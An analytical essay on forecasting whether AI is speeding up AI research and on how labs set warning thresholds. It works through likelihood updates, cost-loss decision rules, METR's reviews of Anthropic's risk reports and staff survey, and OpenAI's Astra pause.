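She should also say what would change her weights. After six months, the slow trend predicts a reading of about 9 hours, the fast trend about 14 hours, and a step that has already happened about 57 hours. If readings are typically off by a factor of 1.5, a reading of 9 hours should raise the weight on the slow trend from 30% to 47%, and a reading of 14 hours should lower it to 21%. A reading of 40 hours should raise the weight on the step from 10% to 67%, but she would need a reading from a later model to tell whether the old rate had resumed.

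Time horizon estimates for individual models are often less precise than that. With an interval as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, a 9-hour reading would raise the probability of the slow trend only to about 38%. An average over several models, or the horizon at 80% success, would be a better observation to name.

The same approach works for METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord finds progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.4, after allowing for the one-time gain that usually comes from a much larger training run like the one that produced Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

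If the old rate was 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's index, Ord's reading implies a gain of about 19 points over the next year, and METR's estimate implies 26. With a typical scatter of 1.5 points, the two predictions would take about eight months to differ by three times that amount. A forecaster also needs a third hypothesis, in which the speed-up keeps growing, because METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months. If the rate doubled again halfway through the year, the gain would be 39 points. Averaging the three predictions would hide how much they differ.

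### Choosing indicators in advance

People can agree much more easily on what an indicator reading means before anyone has seen it. Anthropic's staff surveys show why. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to make its researchers about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a much lower figure.

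Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", which are algorithmic improvements that get more out of the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour productivity must keep rising to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that doubling the pace today would require labour to be about ten times as productive, but she considers this very uncertain.

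Anthropic's staff now report a 12-fold gain. That is far less than a doubling requires by the company's April estimate, but more than enough by Cotra's. Forecasters who don't settle on the required figure before they see the survey can fit the result to either view.

An indicator also needs a trigger, which is the reading that will count as an alarm. In the earlier example of an index that rises by 15 points a year, with a typical scatter of 1.5 points and ten new models a year, these are two possible triggers for a doubling of the rate:

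| Alarm if a model is above the trend by | Chance of a false alarm each year | Time after a doubling until the expected score reaches the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 21% | 2.4 months |
| 4.5 points | 1% | 3.6 months |

Waiting five more weeks removes nearly all the false alarms. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how long the response takes. If a developer needs six months to improve its security, it will be late with either trigger, and at the doubled rate, those six months will bring as much progress as a year did before. That developer would need an indicator that changes before the scores do.

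In the spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommended tracking the efficiency of algorithms over time, along with spending on the various inputs to AI research. Both could change before a better model exists. The amount of code engineers produce is a poor indicator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times its earlier level, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Code that is easier to produce would push this number up whether or not research had sped up, so its likelihood ratio is probably low.

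The best indicators are the hardest for outsiders to see. According to thezvi, METR could see Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency and its spending on AI agents, but the public mostly has to wait for releases and company reports. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and that the August edition disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. An outside forecaster relying on such data should allow for the delay in the lead time, or ask for an evaluator with earlier access.

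### How likely must a jump be before it pays to act?

A developer can be justified in preparing for a jump even if one is unlikely. Suppose that acting causes a loss of C whether or not a jump comes, and prevents a loss of L if one does. If the probability of a jump is p, the expected loss from doing nothing is pL, so acting is better when pL > C, or p > C/L. With C = 1 and L = 20, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 5%.

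Ambiguous evidence can justify action under this rule because the required probability is low. A forecaster who already gives a jump a 10% chance should act without any new evidence. One who gives it 4% is just below the threshold. A reading with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, about the most that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could support, would raise her probability to 5.5%. She should then act, even though the evidence fits both hypotheses nearly equally well.

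Most alarms can therefore be false without anyone having made a mistake. If the probability of a jump is exactly 5% each time, a developer would act 20 times for every jump, at a total cost of 20, and prevent one loss of 20.

A better indicator is valuable only if it changes what people do. In the earlier example with 100 jumps in 1,000 periods, a coarse measurement gave 180 false alarms and a fine one gave 27. With C = 1 and L = 20, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a jump exceeds 5%. A developer with the coarse measurement should therefore act even when the sign is absent, since 40 of those 760 periods, or 5.3%, still lead to a jump. The measurement never changes the decision, so it has no value here. With the fine measurement, the chance of a jump without the sign is 4.4%, so the developer can save its money in those periods. Its total cost falls from 1,000 to 887, including the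 losses from the 40 jumps for which it didn't prepare.

False alarms can do harm beyond the wasted preparation. After several, staff may stop taking the next one seriously, and a government may stop listening. Let R be this extra harm, which arises only if no jump comes. Acting is then worthwhile when C + (1 − p)R < pL, or p > (C + R)/(L + R). If R is 1, the required probability rises from 5% to 9.5%. It also rises if the safeguards only partly work. If they prevent half the loss, the basic rule, without R, gives 10%.

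Different responses can start at different probabilities. If extra testing costs 0.1 and a pause in training costs 8, and each would prevent the same loss of 20, testing is justified at 0.5% and a pause only at 40%. A developer can begin with the cheap measures and keep the expensive ones for stronger evidence, as long as there will still be time to carry them out. It can also wait if a decisive test is due before the work on safeguards has to start. The simple rule omits this option because it assumes that the developer must either act now or not act at all.

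The threshold also depends on whose loss L measures. If the developer would bear only a quarter of the damage, its own L is 5 and it will want to wait until the probability reaches 20%, while everyone else would want it to act at 5%. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough", and that governments, universities and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds. The arithmetic supports involving outsiders, though they may also underestimate C because they don't bear it.

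### Warning thresholds in Anthropic's policy

Developers turn this kind of reasoning into commitments in their safety policies, which set out the safeguards that must be in place when models reach a given level of ability. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level's thresholds and its "warning sign evaluations" before training models that reached the current level. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the May 2025 version outlined the thresholds but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

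By February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked how likely the model was to reach that level within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it, and the lowest answer they could give was "<50% chance". Five people initially chose a higher answer. After Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages, 15 of the 16 had answered under 50%, and one had never directly answered the question.

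METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey. Anthropic had also followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. In the survey's introduction, it told staff that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and in the crucial table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

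The more basic problem is that employees who thought 1% and employees who thought 40% had to tick the same box. If the company should act at 5%, those estimates should have led it to opposite decisions. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

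Anthropic's policy now has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research without replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. METR thought the February report had overlooked this case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the definitions of the risk thresholds, once simple statements, are now more detailed.

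Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal by the time it reaches this point, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

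### How the parties read the same numbers

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

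METR had access to both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's review of the report found that catastrophic risk was low and that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

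No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The interval around METR's later estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. If only AI's share of the speed-up counts, which METR put at about 80%, the chance is nearer 20%. Both are far above the 5% threshold that follows from C = 1 and L = 20. A developer that accepted those values would therefore have had its safeguards under way whichever estimate it preferred, and it would have mattered very little whether the result was above or below 2.

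The wording of the threshold also leaves room for dispute about the baseline and the cause of the speed-up. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If some long stretch of that earlier period was 15% faster than its average, a speed-up of 1.9 becomes 1.65. METR's figures also imply that AI contributed a factor of only about 1.7, which is too little if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace. It may be enough if the policy requires only that the doubling can plausibly be attributed to AI, since METR attributed most of the speed-up to it.

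The word "expect" also matters, because a company can cross the threshold based on a forecast. In its filing for a stock market listing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation, thought it already had. Within days Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this partly on what it expected from its next models. Rodriguez notes that the company said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do in response.

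By then, almost three months had passed since the public read "not yet by a factor of 2". If progress had doubled in speed, that is nearly six months of progress at the old pace. The August report deserves more criticism for this delay than for the difference between 1.97 and 2, because a warning threshold is meant to give people time. Anthropic could have avoided most of the problem by publishing the probability that it had crossed the threshold, which would have revealed little about how it trains its models.

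### Other ways to set a threshold

Google's warning threshold for cyberattacks is based on a score. Newman and colleagues describe how the company reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved enough on cyberattack tasks to pass its "early warning alert threshold". The worry was that a model could cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. A score on a fixed set of tasks requires no baseline or theory of what caused it, so people have much less room to dispute whether a model has passed. They can still disagree about what passing means, since a model might do well on the tasks without making real attacks cheaper. And once models saturate the tasks, scores can't be used to distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

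OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is closer to the C/L rule. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the model's development after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. According to the newsletter's headline, Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold, but Reuters reported that OpenAI said at the time only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached that level. OpenAI acted despite this uncertainty, more than three weeks before it formally classified Astra as critical.

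A policy that requires action unless the developer can rule out a danger is triggered by a low probability of that danger, though the exact probability is rarely specified. If "rule out" means less than a 5% chance, the policy is equivalent to acting when p > C/L with the figures used here. Anthropic's private statement in August that it plausibly exceeded a factor of 2 would have triggered such a policy immediately. Such a policy also produces more false alarms, which create a growing temptation to redefine the threshold. A developer can make redefining it harder by fixing the probability, the measure and the person who judges it before the next model finishes training.
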